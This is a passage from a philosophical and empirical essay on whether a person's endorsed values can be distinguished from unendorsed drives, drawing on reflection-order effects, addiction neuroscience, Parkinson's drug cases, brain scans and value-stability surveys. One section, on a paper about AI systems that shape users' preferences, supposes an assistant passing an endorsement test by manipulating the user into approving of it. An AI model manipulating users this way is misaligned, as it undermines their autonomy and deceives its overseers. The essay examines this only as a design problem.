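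| | Teacher first | Running total | Teacher last | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Teacher, −2 | −2 | Meals, +2 | +2 |
| Step 2 | Meals, +1 | −1 | Calls, +1 | +3 |
| Step 3 | Calls, +½ | −½ | Teacher, −1 | +2 |

She has considered the same three things both times, but she disowns the guilt in one case and endorses it in the other. Considering them all again doesn't change either result. If she already leans against the guilt, they add up to −2 + 1 + ½ = −½, so she still leans against it. If she leans towards it, they add up to 2 + 1 − 1 = 2, so she still leans towards it. Of the six possible orders, she ends up disowning the guilt in the two that begin with the teacher and endorsing it in the other four.

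Some of the halving may be just a bias that ideal reflection would remove. But what Ruth already believes about the congregation is also relevant to what the next fact means, so the order in which she considers the facts can lead her to different readings, neither of them obviously a mistake. If she has just learned that the teacher frightened children to keep attendance up, a month of free meals may look partly like recruitment. If she remembers the meals first, the teacher may look like a clumsy woman who was worried about the children's souls.

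In this example, every order of considerations leads Ruth to the same view if the discount is small enough. Let *d* be the fraction of its full weight that an opposing consideration keeps. If Ruth leans against the guilt, her total is −2 + 3*d*, which stays negative only if *d* is below two thirds. Above that, she ends up endorsing the guilt whatever the order. More generally, her final view would have to depend on which considerations she has met and not on when she met them. This requires either that early considerations have little effect on how she weighs later ones, or that she can reread the early ones without the leaning they produced. It also requires that no consideration permanently changes her standards for weighing the rest, as the egoist novel does. Whether these conditions hold depends partly on Ruth's psychology, and they may hold for her views about smoking but not for her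 views about church.

### What happens when people think about their reasons

Psychologists have tested a modest form of reflection by asking people to think about why they like or value something. In *Introspecting about Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, Timothy Wilson and colleagues (1993) let 43 students choose a poster to take home. Some posters were reproductions of Impressionist and similar paintings, and others were humorous pictures of animals. Before choosing, half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster. About 36 percent of those who gave reasons chose a humorous poster, compared with 5 percent of the others. When the researchers phoned a few weeks later, the students who had given reasons were less satisfied with their choice.

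Wilson attributes this to people relying on the reasons that are easiest to put into words, and it is easier to say why a cat is funny than why a painting is beautiful. The sample was small, and the difference in choices amounts to about seven students. Similarly, in an earlier experiment by Wilson and Jonathan Schooler (1991), students who analysed their reasons for liking or disliking strawberry jams agreed less with expert tasters. Ap Dijksterhuis and Zeger van Olden (2006) found that people who had been distracted before choosing a poster were happier with it weeks later than people who had thought carefully. But Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues (2015) found no benefit of distraction for complex choices in a study with 399 participants. That doesn't refute the 1993 result, since choosing after being distracted is different from choosing without listing reasons, but it is a reason to be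 cautious about small studies in this area.

In *Values as Truisms* (1998), Gregory Maio and James Olson proposed that many values are like the belief that people should brush their teeth, which nearly everybody accepts and hardly anybody has had to defend. In their experiments, students who analysed their reasons for values they considered important then changed their ratings of how important those values were. Students didn't change their ratings when the researchers had first given them arguments supporting the values.

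Mark Bernard, Maio and Olson (2003) followed this up in *The Vulnerability of Values to Attack*. Participants read an essay arguing against equality, and those who had prepared a defence of it beforehand resisted the essay better than those who hadn't. In a related study from 2001, Maio, Olson and colleagues found that people who had thought about reasons for a value were more likely to act on it.

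A defender of idealised reflection can fairly object that ten minutes with a questionnaire falls far short of full information and enough time. Wilson's students may even support this objection, since their later disappointment suggests that the exercise briefly hid a steadier preference. Still, the experiments, especially Maio and Olson's, make it hard to treat reflection as simply discovering values that were already there. If a value weakens when a person has no arguments ready for it but holds when somebody supplies them, then whether it survives depends partly on how well prepared she is to argue. Huckleberry Finn likewise had no arguments ready for his sympathy for Jim. Ruth has never needed an argument for loving her son, and it would be strange to think she endorses the love less for that reason.

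### Choosing when to ask

Even if everyone agreed on how Ruth should reflect, they would have to decide when to take her answer. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, a paper posted in July 2026, make this choice explicit. Their subject is AI systems that change what their users want, and they propose limits on how such systems may do so. They write θₜ for a person's preferences at time *t*, and τ for the whole course of events up to an end date *T*, including changes in her preferences and beliefs. The measure D(τ; θ_T) is high if, by her preferences at *T*, she would rather that things had gone differently in some readily available way. The system meets the requirement of reflective endorsement if

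D(τ; θ_T) < ε,

where ε is the amount of dissatisfaction that the designers are willing to tolerate.

Suppose that an AI assistant talks Ruth out of her guilt, and that the threshold ε is 3 on a dissatisfaction scale from 0 to 10. A month later she is relieved to have her Sundays back, and her dissatisfaction is 1. Five years later the two lonely members have died, and she regrets that she stopped ringing them, so it is 6. After thirty years she hardly thinks about it, and it is 1 again. The assistant's influence passes at one month, fails at five years and passes at thirty. Kanwal and Tran call their measure "horizon-relative" for this reason, and mention that one could instead use a window of time or discount later regret. These alternatives still require a choice about how to weigh the scores. The average of Ruth's three scores is about 2.7, which passes, while a rule based on her worst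 score would fail the assistant.

What Ruth prefers later isn't necessarily more reflective, either. θ_T is whatever she prefers at *T*, when she may be tired or ill, and the assistant has helped shape it. An assistant could pass by making her approve of what it did, as the skilful hypnotist would. Kanwal and Tran therefore separately limit how far and how fast her preferences may move from where they would have gone under some baseline, and how much the assistant may reduce the accuracy of her factual beliefs. These limits should catch crude manipulation, but somebody has to choose the baseline. Ruth's guilt might have developed quite differently if she had talked to nobody than if she had talked to her old minister.

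One could try to avoid choosing a date by requiring a policy to be acceptable under every set of preferences Ruth might have. Kanwal and Tran discuss such a criterion from Micah Carroll and colleagues, which accepts a policy only if it is at least as good as inaction under every set. Inaction always passes, and they expect that the criterion would often recommend it. Ruth would then probably keep her guilt even if she didn't endorse it, because no proposal to change it could satisfy every version of her.

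## Whether the brain separates values from drives

All the tests so far rely on what Ruth thinks or feels about her own motives, and they give conflicting results about her guilt. Brain evidence could help if one system in the brain produced endorsed values and another produced unendorsed drives, as Plato's divided soul would suggest. We could then find out which system produces her guilt without first settling what endorsement is. Neuroscientists have found divisions in how the brain motivates behaviour, but the best-supported ones seem to have endorsed and unendorsed motives on both sides.

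### "Wanting" and liking

In the 1980s, most researchers thought that dopamine, a chemical some brain cells use to signal others, produced the pleasure of food and drugs. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge tested this by watching rats' faces. Rats, like human infants, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. Terry Robinson and Berridge (2024) recount in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* that rats that had lost 98 to 99 percent of the dopamine in the relevant regions never ate or drank voluntarily, but still licked their lips when researchers put a sugar solution in their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food harder without making them like it more.

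Berridge concluded that dopamine is responsible for "wanting" (his quotation marks) and that pleasure, or *liking*, depends on other mechanisms. "Wanting", or *incentive salience*, is the pull that a reward or a cue for it exerts on attention and behaviour. People can "want" something without having a goal in mind or even noticing the pull. In one study that Robinson and Berridge describe, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They insisted that both were placebos and that they were trying them equally, but they kept pressing the cocaine button more.

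"Wanting" can also change much faster than learning would allow. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Mike Robinson and Berridge (2013) trained 12 rats with metal levers that slid out of the wall. Whenever one lever appeared, a tube squirted water about three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. A second lever was paired with sugar water, and a third with nothing. The rats soon learned to turn away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

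After at least 50 of these pairings, the researchers gave the rats injections that mimic a severe lack of sodium, a state the rats had never been in before. The next day, the researchers presented the levers without any salt or sugar. The rats went to the salt lever the first time it appeared, and sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They pressed it over 1,000 percent more than on any previous day, although salt that strong had always tasted disgusting to them. Their behaviour towards the other two levers did not change. Once their sodium levels had recovered, they lost much of their attraction to the salt lever.

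Robinson and Berridge explain this with an equation. Leaving out a term for later rewards, the pull of a cue is

r + log κ,

where r is the value the animal has learned and κ (kappa) represents the present state of its brain and body. While the animal remains in the state in which it learned, κ is 1, so log κ is 0 and the cue keeps its learned value. Suppose that the salt lever has a learned value of −2 and that the lack of sodium raises κ to 20. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so the pull becomes +1 without any new learning.

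This experiment isn't a pure case of "wanting" without liking, because over 80 percent of the rats also licked their lips at the salt lever, as if they already expected to enjoy the salt. In experiments that offer a purer case, researchers stimulated part of a rat's amygdala whenever the rat encountered an electrified rod. Normal rats avoid the rod after one or two shocks. The stimulated rats kept returning to touch it and even climbed over a barrier to reach it, although nothing suggested they had come to like the shocks.

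### How the addiction theory stands

Terry Robinson and Berridge proposed in 1993 that repeated drug use makes some people's dopamine systems over-responsive to drug cues, for months or years after they stop. These people "want" the drug more, while their liking for it stays the same or declines. In the 2024 review, Robinson and Berridge defend their own theory, but some of the human evidence they cite is good. In a ten-year study of drinkers, those who developed alcohol use disorder reported wanting alcohol more over time, while their liking for it remained high and stable. The theory also fits evidence that cravings depend on circumstances. For example, flight attendants who smoke typically don't crave a cigarette until a long flight is nearly over.

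Other researchers think that people with addictions take drugs mainly to escape distress, out of habit, or because the parts of the brain responsible for self-control have stopped working properly. Robinson and Berridge accept that distress and poor control contribute. But they point out that people relapse long after withdrawal has ended, and that someone who has to find money and a dealer every day is hardly acting out of habit. Whether addiction involves too much dopamine activity or too little is less settled, since some studies find that people with addictions have fewer dopamine receptors of one type and others don't.

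If the theory is broadly right, it explains how Ruth could crave a cigarette she would barely enjoy and doesn't think worth having. It would also give a mechanism for Watson's idea that appetite can move a person independently of her judgement.

But the distinction between "wanting" and liking isn't the distinction between unendorsed drives and endorsed values. Ruth "wants" things she endorses, such as her son's company, and his voice across a playground presumably catches her attention much as a packet of cigarettes does. She can also like things without endorsing them. For example, she might enjoy hearing that a rival has failed and wish she didn't. The rats that lost their dopamine stopped pursuing anything at all, rather than losing only their worse motives. Patients with Parkinson's disease, which destroys dopamine cells, can likewise become apathetic about rewards in general and still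 give normal ratings of how much they like chocolate and milkshakes.

### Drives added by a drug

Treatment for Parkinson's disease also provides the clearest human case of a drive that comes from outside. Doctors often treat the disease with *dopamine agonists*, drugs that act directly on dopamine receptors. The drugs help patients move, but some patients also start to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively.

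*Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson's Disease* (2019) describes Ms. A, a conscientious patient with no history of significant gambling. Four to six months after starting the agonist pramipexole, she noticed that her occasional casino trips were getting longer and that she was spending more than the $40 she allowed herself. Over the next two years she gambled away $1 million, some of it from the family business. She knew this was harmful and felt as if someone had programmed her to gamble. She also ate large amounts of junk food without enjoying it, which fits the idea of "wanting" without liking, although gambling did make her euphoric. Within 10 to 14 days of stopping the drug, she began to feel like her usual self. A brief trial of another agonist brought similar problems back.

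Her losses were extreme, but the side effect is common. The DOMINION study interviewed 3,090 treated patients in the United States and Canada and found at least one such disorder in 13.6 percent. The figure was 17.1 percent among patients taking an agonist and 6.9 percent among those not taking one. Compulsive buying (5.7 percent) and gambling (5.0 percent) were the most common, followed by binge eating (4.3 percent) and compulsive sexual behaviour (3.5 percent).

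Far more patients have an impulse control disorder at some point than at any one time. *Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease* (Corvol, 2018) followed patients for up to five years. Among the 306 who had no such disorder at the start, an estimated 46.1 percent developed one within five years. The estimate was 51.5 percent for those who had ever taken an agonist and 12.4 percent for those who never had, though this last figure is imprecise. These studies didn't assign patients to drugs at random, but the risk rose with both the dose and the length of treatment, and the disorders gradually went away after patients stopped taking agonists. Two other studies found that these symptoms were no more common in untreated patients than in healthy people. These findings are hard to explain unless the drugs cause most of the cases.

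Some patients disown these urges, as we would expect if a motive's origin decided whether a person endorsed it. Ms. A did, and so did a woman in *True vignettes*, a collection of cases, who became fascinated with vacuum cleaners while taking an agonist. She bought several and found her own interest bizarre.

Other patients accept the drug's effects. In *A qualitative study exploring the clinical phenomenology and impact of hypersexuality*, Tayim, Panicker and colleagues (2024) interviewed nine people with Parkinson's disease whose sexual desire had increased sharply. All nine thought their medication was mainly responsible. Six nevertheless said their increased sexuality fitted their personal values, and one of them felt she should have had more sex earlier in life. The other three thought it conflicted with their values. One man, who called himself a "horrible person", had been visiting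 bath houses for up to six hours a day.

We can't tell from nine volunteers how common either attitude is. Most of them also said that the change had harmed their lives overall. The drug may have affected their judgement as well as their desire, since most were still taking dopamine medication when they gave their answers. Still, patients with the same disease, similar drugs and similar new desires differed in whether they endorsed those desires, even though they knew a drug had caused them.

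Patients also don't always recognise that an urge has an external cause. In a Swedish survey, *Recognition, management, and patient perspectives of impulsive-compulsive disorders in Parkinson's disease* (Wolfschlag, Cedergren Weber and colleagues, 2025), 24 of the 43 affected patients said they had themselves noticed the connection between their behaviour and their medication. Some of the other 19 may have thought they had taken up a new hobby or were in the mood to shop.

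People close to the patient can't reliably supply the missing information. Staubo, Størset and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating impulse control disorders in people with Parkinson's disease*, asked 42 patients and their caregivers to fill in the same questionnaire about the patient's behaviour. The two groups' average total scores were almost equal, at 8.7 and 8.4, but a patient's score and their caregiver's could differ by as much as 19 points in either direction. Three patients scored above the cut-off for compulsive sexuality on their own answers, but none of the three did on their caregivers' answers.

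### Reason against appetite in the scanner

Plato's picture suggests a different division, between a system that pursues immediate rewards and another that restrains it. Samuel McClure and colleagues (2004) reported evidence for something like this when they scanned people choosing between smaller gift certificates sooner and larger ones later. Regions associated with emotion and reward responded more when one of the certificates was available immediately, while regions at the side of the frontal lobes and in the parietal lobes responded to all the choices. But Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher (2007) found that activity in the regions associated with emotion and reward also tracked how much people valued delayed rewards, which suggests that the brain evaluates both kinds of reward in much the same place.

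Todd Hare, Colin Camerer and Antonio Rangel (2009) studied self-control more directly, by scanning 37 people who said they were dieting. Participants rated 50 foods separately for taste and health. Each participant then chose between a reference food, which they had rated as neutral on both, and each of the other foods. Participants had to eat what they had chosen in one randomly selected trial, so the choices were real. The researchers classified 19 of the dieters as self-controllers, who took health into account, and 18 as non-self-controllers, who chose by taste.

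In both groups, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes, increased the more the participant favoured the food. This activity reflected the food's taste in both groups, but reflected its healthiness only in the self-controllers. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which is higher up and further to the side, was more active when people exercised self-control, and its activity correlated with that of the ventromedial region. Hare and his colleagues concluded that there is one value signal and that the dorsolateral region adjusts it.

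Suppose a chocolate bar scores +2 for taste and −2 for health. A self-controller who weights taste at 0.4 and health at 0.6 values the bar at 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4 and declines it. A dieter who gives taste the same weight but health none values it at +0.8 and eats it. Each decides from a single total, without a separate "reason" system overriding desire.

The first half of Hare's conclusion has held up better than the second. Christin Scholz and colleagues (2022) repeated the study using a preregistered plan. They found the value signal again, and the two groups again differed in whether it reflected health. But they didn't find a significant difference between the groups in dorsolateral activity during successful self-control, and their results depended on how they analysed the data.

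Bernd Figner and colleagues (2010) tested the causal role of the nearby lateral prefrontal cortex by disrupting it with magnetic pulses. When they disrupted the left side, people chose immediate rewards more often, which suggests that the region helps with self-control. But people's ratings of how attractive the rewards were didn't change, as they might have if the region worked by adjusting value. Cendri Hutcherson and colleagues (2012) found value signals in both the ventromedial and dorsolateral regions while people tried to raise or lower their cravings for food. The relative influence of the two signals on choice depended on what people were trying to do. So the idea of a single value signal may be too simple, but two value signals with changing influence still don't closely resemble a division between reason and appetite.

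None of these models shows where endorsement occurs in the brain. All 37 people in the 2009 study said they were dieting, so the non-self-controllers presumably cared about their diets too. But their ventromedial activity didn't reflect how healthy the food was, so someone who inferred their values from that signal would have concluded that they valued only taste. The signal seems to track what a person is about to choose, even when, like Frankfurt's unwilling addict, the person doesn't endorse the desire behind the choice.

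Dorsolateral activity wouldn't show which motives a person endorses either, even if its role in self-control were certain. People can use self-control to act on motives they would disown on reflection. Huckleberry Finn, for example, would have needed a lot of self-control to turn Jim in.

### Byrnes's proposal

Steven Byrnes, who works on AI alignment, has proposed a more ambitious account of how the brain could produce both the drives and the feeling of disowning them. It centres on *valence*, which he defines in the *Introduction* to his series on the subject (2023) as a signal that determines whether the brain keeps or discards a thought. Suppose Ruth thinks of opening the window. If the thought has positive valence, it persists and she probably gets up and opens the window. If the valence is negative, her brain drops the thought and produces another. Valence is closer to Berridge's "wanting"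 than to pleasure, since fetching a sweater from upstairs can have positive valence without being enjoyable.

Byrnes's second post, *Valence & Normativity* (2023), builds an account of values from this in several steps:

1. All valence ultimately comes from *innate drives*, which are circuits, mostly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, that the genes specify. Some make pain bad and eating when hungry good. Others underlie compassion, revenge, guilt and the wish for others to like or admire us.
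2. The brain learns to predict valence, so valence spreads from one thought to another. If opening a social media site often leads to a pleasing notification, the thought of opening the site becomes attractive too. In this way even a wish for justice can get its force from innate social drives, by a long route.
3. People also have thoughts about themselves. A smoker who wants to quit notices that her urge to smoke keeps getting in the way, so the thought of having that urge acquires negative valence. The urge is now ego-dystonic.
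4. Whether she smokes depends partly on where her attention goes. If she thinks about the taste of the cigarette, the thought of smoking has positive valence. If she pictures herself from the outside as someone who is giving in again, it has negative valence.
5. When she tells someone what she values, the thought that moves her is mainly the thought of saying it. How the words will reflect on her is then very prominent, while the smoking or not smoking is some way off. So the values people state lean towards what looks good in self-reflection, even when they are completely sincere.

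On this account, Ruth's craving and her rejection of it are the same kind of thing, but the craving is about cigarettes and the rejection is about Ruth. This is close to Frankfurt's view of desires about desires, and it is open to Watson's objection that the second desire is just another desire competing with the first.

Byrnes's account strengthens that complaint by giving a reason to suspect the second desire in particular. Ruth may disown her wish for admiration because she thinks vain people are unattractive. If so, the innate drive to be liked helps produce both the wish and her disapproval of it, and we can't treat the disapproval as coming from something separate from her drives. She might still be right to disapprove, but Byrnes thinks reflection needn't have a fixed answer to reach, because the result may depend on the path she takes, as it did with her guilt about church.

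Byrnes proposed this hypothesis in two blog posts, neither of which reports an experiment designed to test it. Some apparent counterexamples can't refute it. Ruth may go to the dentist against what feels like every inclination, but Byrnes says it should seem "almost tautological" that people do things exactly when the thought of them has positive valence. So something must have motivated her, even if only the wish to get it over with. The claim that every motive goes back to innate drives is also hard to test, because the list of drives is long and incomplete. A defender could add another drive to explain any motive that the known ones didn't.

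Other parts of the proposal are easier to test. It requires a common signal that determines which thoughts persist and lead to action. Evidence that several systems can each start an action independently, with no shared signal downstream, would count heavily against the proposal. Hutcherson's two value signals are not enough to show this, since both might feed into a later one.

The salt experiment is another check. The rats had learned only that the lever meant something disgusting, yet they approached it before tasting any salt in their new state. A learned prediction of valence would have kept them away. Byrnes allows innate drives to override learned predictions, but that would explain the rats' approach only if the drive for salt responded to the expectation of saltiness alone.

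His claim about stated values also predicts that people will describe their values in more flattering terms when they are thinking about how they appear, and that moving their attention from their self-image to immediate sensations will change what they choose. If neither happened, step 5 would be doubtful. Hare, Jonathan Malmaud and Rangel (2011) found that people who were asked to consider the healthiness of foods made healthier choices, and that their ventromedial activity became more sensitive to health. This is compatible with the prediction about attention, but most theories of choice would predict it as well.

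### What a scan could show

Present scanners are much too coarse to detect something as specific as Ruth's guilt about missing church. But if they improve, researchers could scan thousands of people while they think about motives they have already labelled as endorsed or unendorsed. A computer program might then learn to predict the labels from brain activity, perhaps very accurately.

The participants would have had to label their motives by answering some question. If the researchers asked whether the thing they desired was worth having, the program would learn to apply Watson's test. If they asked whether part of them would miss the desire if it disappeared, it would learn something closer to Sripada's. The first program would probably label Ruth's guilt as unendorsed, and the second might well label it as endorsed. Both could be reading her brain correctly, since it presumably contains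 both her judgements and her cares, but the scan would not show whether endorsement consists in the judgements or the cares.

We would learn even less by scanning only the part of her brain that produces a motive. The dopamine system might have looked much the same in the patients who accepted their new sexual desires and those who rejected them. They would differ in how the desire related to the rest of what they thought and cared about, so a scan would have to cover that too.

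A good enough scan could still answer some factual questions that bear on endorsement. For example, it might show whether Ruth's guilt comes from affection for her old congregation or only from habit. If it comes from affection, the tests would still give different results.

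## How far people's values stay the same over the years

A well-defined boundary has to stay in the same place over time, but a brain scan shows only a person's state on the day of the scan. Psychologists have better evidence on stability because they have asked the same people about their values again after several years. Most of the recent studies use Shalom Schwartz's theory, which defines values as broad goals that guide behaviour across many situations.

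### How psychologists measure values

Schwartz's original theory has ten kinds of value: universalism (concern for all people and for nature), benevolence (care for people close to oneself), conformity, tradition, security, power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation and self-direction. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) describes his two main questionnaires. In the Schwartz Value Survey, people rate 57 value terms from −1 (opposed to their values) to 7 (of supreme importance). In the Portrait Values Questionnaire, they read descriptions of imaginary people and say how similar each one is to them. One example is a woman who finds success very important and hopes that others will recognise what she achieves. Most people rate most values as fairly important, so researchers often subtract each respondent's average rating from each of their scores.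 The result shows how much the respondent cares about a value compared with their other values.

Researchers can ask whether people keep their rank among other people, or whether each person keeps the order of her own values. Either can change while the other stays the same. If a war made everybody care more about security, everyone could keep the same rank on security even as it overtook freedom in each person's own order. Ruth might put benevolence first and power last all her life, but go from valuing benevolence slightly more than most people to valuing it slightly less. The order of her own values matters more for the boundary between endorsed values and unendorsed drives, since what Ruth endorses doesn't depend on what her neighbours think.

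Researchers report both kinds of stability as correlations. A correlation of 1 means that the order has stayed the same, and 0 means that the earlier answers are no help in predicting the later ones. To see what the numbers in between mean, pick two people at random from a survey, one of whom values tradition more than the other. If the scores from the two dates jointly follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with correlation r, the chance that the same person still values tradition more at the later date is

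1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

If r is 0.6, arcsin(r) is about 0.64 radians, and dividing by π gives about 0.20, so the chance is about 70 percent, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. It is about 60 percent if r is 0.3 and about 80 percent if r is 0.8. Psychologists would usually call a correlation of 0.6 fairly high, but it still means that about three pairs in ten change places. Many of those pairs will have been close together to begin with.

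### What the long-term studies found

Values seem to become steadier between the mid-teens and the late twenties. Vecchione, Spagnolo and colleagues (*Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence*, 2025) surveyed high-school students four times between ages 15 and 18. In an earlier Italian study, Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues (*Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, 2016) surveyed young adults three times, four years apart. Among studies that include older adults, Lake, Bardi and colleagues (*A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, 2024) surveyed Australians twice, and Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (*Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, 2022) surveyed Dutch people aged 16 to 84 seven times between 2008 and 2020.

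| Study | People | Interval | Rank among others | Order of own values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vecchione, Spagnolo and colleagues | 465 | 3 years | 0.30 to 0.56, depending on the value | 0.66 on average |
| Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues | 270 | 4 years, twice | 0.69, then 0.77 | above 0.45, then above 0.61, for three quarters of people |
| Lake and colleagues | 2,875 | 2 years | 0.55 on average | not reported |
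| Leijen and colleagues | 1,599 | 12 years | 0.44 on average | 0.61 on average |

By the formula above, about 65 percent of Dutch pairs kept their order over the 12 years. People varied widely in how well they kept the order of their own values. The correlation was above 0.70 for half of them but below 0.47 for a quarter, and at least one person's order almost reversed (−0.97). Millennials, the youngest generation in the study, averaged 0.48, compared with 0.64 for baby boomers.

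The figures for each person's own order of values can look more impressive than they are, because most people put caring for their friends above having power, so even two strangers' orders tend to be similar. When Vecchione, Spagnolo and colleagues looked only at what was distinctive about each student's order, the average correlation fell from 0.66 to 0.45. That drop matters if the question is whether Ruth keeps what sets her apart from other people, but less for the boundary, because she can endorse caring for her friends even if everybody else does too.

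Other studies of adults broadly agree. Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016), in *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*, followed 3,962 New Zealanders aged 25 to 75 for three years and found their values highly stable. The exception was women's conservation values (security, conformity and tradition), which were most stable around age 50 and less stable afterwards. The review *Intra-Individual Value Change in Adulthood* covered 25 samples of adults and found moderate to high rank-order stability, even through potentially life-changing transitions.

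People can keep the same rank relative to one another on a value even as they all change in the same direction. Smallenbroek and colleagues found such changes in Germany, using data on 1,209 peace activists over 18 years and 19,566 members of the general population over 26 years. All the broad groups of values kept changing up to about age 40. As people got older, they cared more about other people's welfare and about conservation values, and less about success and power. The general survey covered life goals such as having children and being able to afford things, which match Schwartz's scheme only roughly, but both surveys showed these trends.

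Broad categories may also hide changes. *How your personal values change as you age* (Setionago, 2026) describes a survey by Andrés Gvirtz and colleagues of 80,814 people aged 18 to 75. Older people attached more importance to respect and less to behaving properly, though Schwartz's scheme counts both as conformity. The survey compared different people at different ages, so the difference could be due to generation rather than age. Still, if Ruth's conformity score is the same at 30 and at 60, two opposite changes might have cancelled out.

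### Whether important values are steadier

An average correlation of 0.55 might understate the stability of people's most important values. Lake and colleagues tested this by asking participants to choose the most and least important value in each of 21 sets of five. They estimated how stable each value was at different levels of importance. For power over resources, which includes wealth, the correlation was 0.57 overall, 0.25 around the 20th percentile of importance, and 0.92 around the 80th.

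Seventeen of the 20 values showed roughly this pattern, whereas personality traits such as sociability were about equally stable at every level. Overall, traits were more stable than values, and their average correlation was 0.75. Around the 80th percentile, however, values were more stable, with an average of 0.77 compared with 0.74 for traits. The gap between values and traits may also depend on the questionnaire. *Ethics-Relevant Values in Adulthood* used other scales and found that values were nearly as stable as traits over three years.

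If Lake and colleagues are right, the boundary could be steady around a person's central values and drift around the minor ones. But their scoring may produce some of this pattern. A value's score depends on the ratio of how often a person chose it as most important to how often they chose it as least important. The scores run from 0.25 to 4, with 1 in the middle, so they spread people out more at the top than at the bottom. A check using ordinary rating scales gave similar results, although it didn't follow people over time. Only about 39 percent of the people who took the first survey completed the last one, and those who stayed were older and cared more about security and following rules.

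Caring for family and friends was one of the exceptions, with a correlation of 0.50 around both the 20th and the 80th percentile. Lake and colleagues suggest that social pressure makes people behave caringly however much they personally value caring. Caring is the value on the list closest to Ruth's love for her son, but a rating of caring in general is weak evidence of how steadily she loves one particular child.

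### How measurement error affects the figures

People don't answer a question exactly the same way each time, even when their values haven't changed. They misread an item, or hesitate between two answers and choose a different one the next time. This lowers the correlation between two surveys and makes values look less stable than they are.

Replication Index's *Personality over time* (2021) shows how to correct for this, using figures from a psychologist named Kelly, who began studying engaged couples in the 1930s and surveyed them again 20 years later. For religious values, the correlation was 0.75 over one year and 0.60 over 20 years. Suppose that the questionnaire has a fixed reliability q, and that the true correlation is multiplied by the same factor s every year. Then

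0.75 = q × s and 0.60 = q × s²⁰.

Dividing the second equation by the first gives s¹⁹ = 0.8, so s is about 0.988 and q is about 0.76. The true correlation over 20 years is s²⁰, or about 0.79. Most of the apparent change in the first year was therefore error, and religious values changed much less over the 20 years than the raw correlation of 0.60 suggests. Social values changed more, with a true correlation of about 0.45 over the same period.

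In the Dutch study, the average correlation was about 0.53 between neighbouring surveys (two years apart on average) and 0.44 over 12 years. By the same method, this implies a true 12-year correlation of about 0.80, so about 80 percent of pairs would have kept their order, rather than the 65 percent implied by the uncorrected 0.44.

This correction relies on the rate of change being constant, which it may not be. It also counts every short-lived fluctuation as error. Some fluctuations come from careless answers, but others may be real, as when someone cares more about security in the week after a burglary. Leaving these out makes sense if we want to know Ruth's lasting values, but a brain copy made that week would start with that week's priorities.

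There is some evidence that the stability isn't just people repeating a favourite description of themselves. Dobewall and Aavik (2016), in *Rank-Order Consistency and Profile Stability of Self- and Informant-Reports of Personal Values*, found that other people's reports of someone's values were as stable over three years as the person's own, though friends can also hold on to an old impression.

### Values from one hour to the next

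Long-term surveys ask what is important to people in general, which may differ from what is important to them at a given moment. Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues (2019) call general priorities *value traits* and momentary ones *value states* in *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports*. They asked 374 people, seven times a day for a week, what they had been doing in the last 15 minutes and how important each of nine values had been to them while they did it.

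*Testing the circular structure and importance hierarchy of value states* (Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2018) covers 13,873 such acts. The order of importance of people's value states differed substantially from that of their value traits. The researchers concluded that a value's importance at a given moment depends more on the situation than on the person's general priorities.

A value can be stable even if a person thinks about it only some of the time. Someone who cares deeply about helping friends will seldom think about it while filling in a tax return, because nothing about the task calls for it. Skimina and colleagues compare values to personality traits, since an aggressive person isn't aggressive all the time but is easily provoked. In a later study, *Between- and within-person structures of value traits and value states* (Skimina, Cieciuch and Revelle, 2021), the researchers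 repeated their measurements after five to seven weeks and found that the patterns of which values go together were stable. This is evidence about how values are organised, but people could still shift their priorities within a stable pattern.

The result is more of a problem for anyone who hopes to learn Ruth's values by watching what matters to her during an ordinary week. She might spend most of that week trying to finish things on time, a goal she may not rank very highly.

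### Importance and endorsement

The main limit of all these surveys is that they measure what people call important, not which of their motives they endorse. A respondent might say she is very much like the imaginary woman who hopes that others will recognise her achievements, but wish she weren't. Her answer would count towards her achievement score just as if she were proud of the resemblance.

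A rating of −1 on the Schwartz Value Survey comes closer to disowning something, but it applies to a value, not a motive. Ruth could reject power as a value and still enjoy giving orders. The questionnaires also don't cover her craving for cigarettes, her temper or her guilt. She could come to accept her craving after years of hating it, and her scores might not change.

The ratings are probably closest to Watson's test, since calling something important is much like judging it worth pursuing. So the surveys are reasonable evidence that many of the judgements Watson relied on last for years. They are weaker evidence about Frankfurt's second-order volitions, for which studies of the attitudes people wish they had are more relevant. They provide almost no evidence about whether Ruth's guilt belongs to a lasting care.

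### Whether people expect their values to change

People may also be poor judges of how long their present values will last. *The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) surveyed 2,717 adults aged 18 to 68, recruited through a television programme's website, about how important ten of Schwartz's values were to them. Some participants also answered as they would have ten years earlier, and others as they expected to ten years later. The researchers compared people's predictions with the memories of people ten years older, so the change that 30-year-olds expected by 40 was compared with the change that 40-year-olds remembered since 30.

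At every age, people expected less change than the older group remembered. The gap shrank with age but was still present in people over 50. Quoidbach and colleagues concluded that people think they have finally become who they will always be.

The study didn't follow anyone for ten years, so the older group may have exaggerated how much they had changed. For personality, the researchers compared their results with a separate survey that had tested the same people twice, about nine years apart. The correlation was 0.52 for actual change, 0.51 for remembered change and 0.65 for predicted change, where a higher number means less change. This suggests that the error was in the predictions. But measurement error may explain some of the difference, because it affects two tests taken years apart more than two answers given in one sitting. Jarrett (2013) points out in *"The end of history illusion"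 illusion* that the study of values had no such check on memory.

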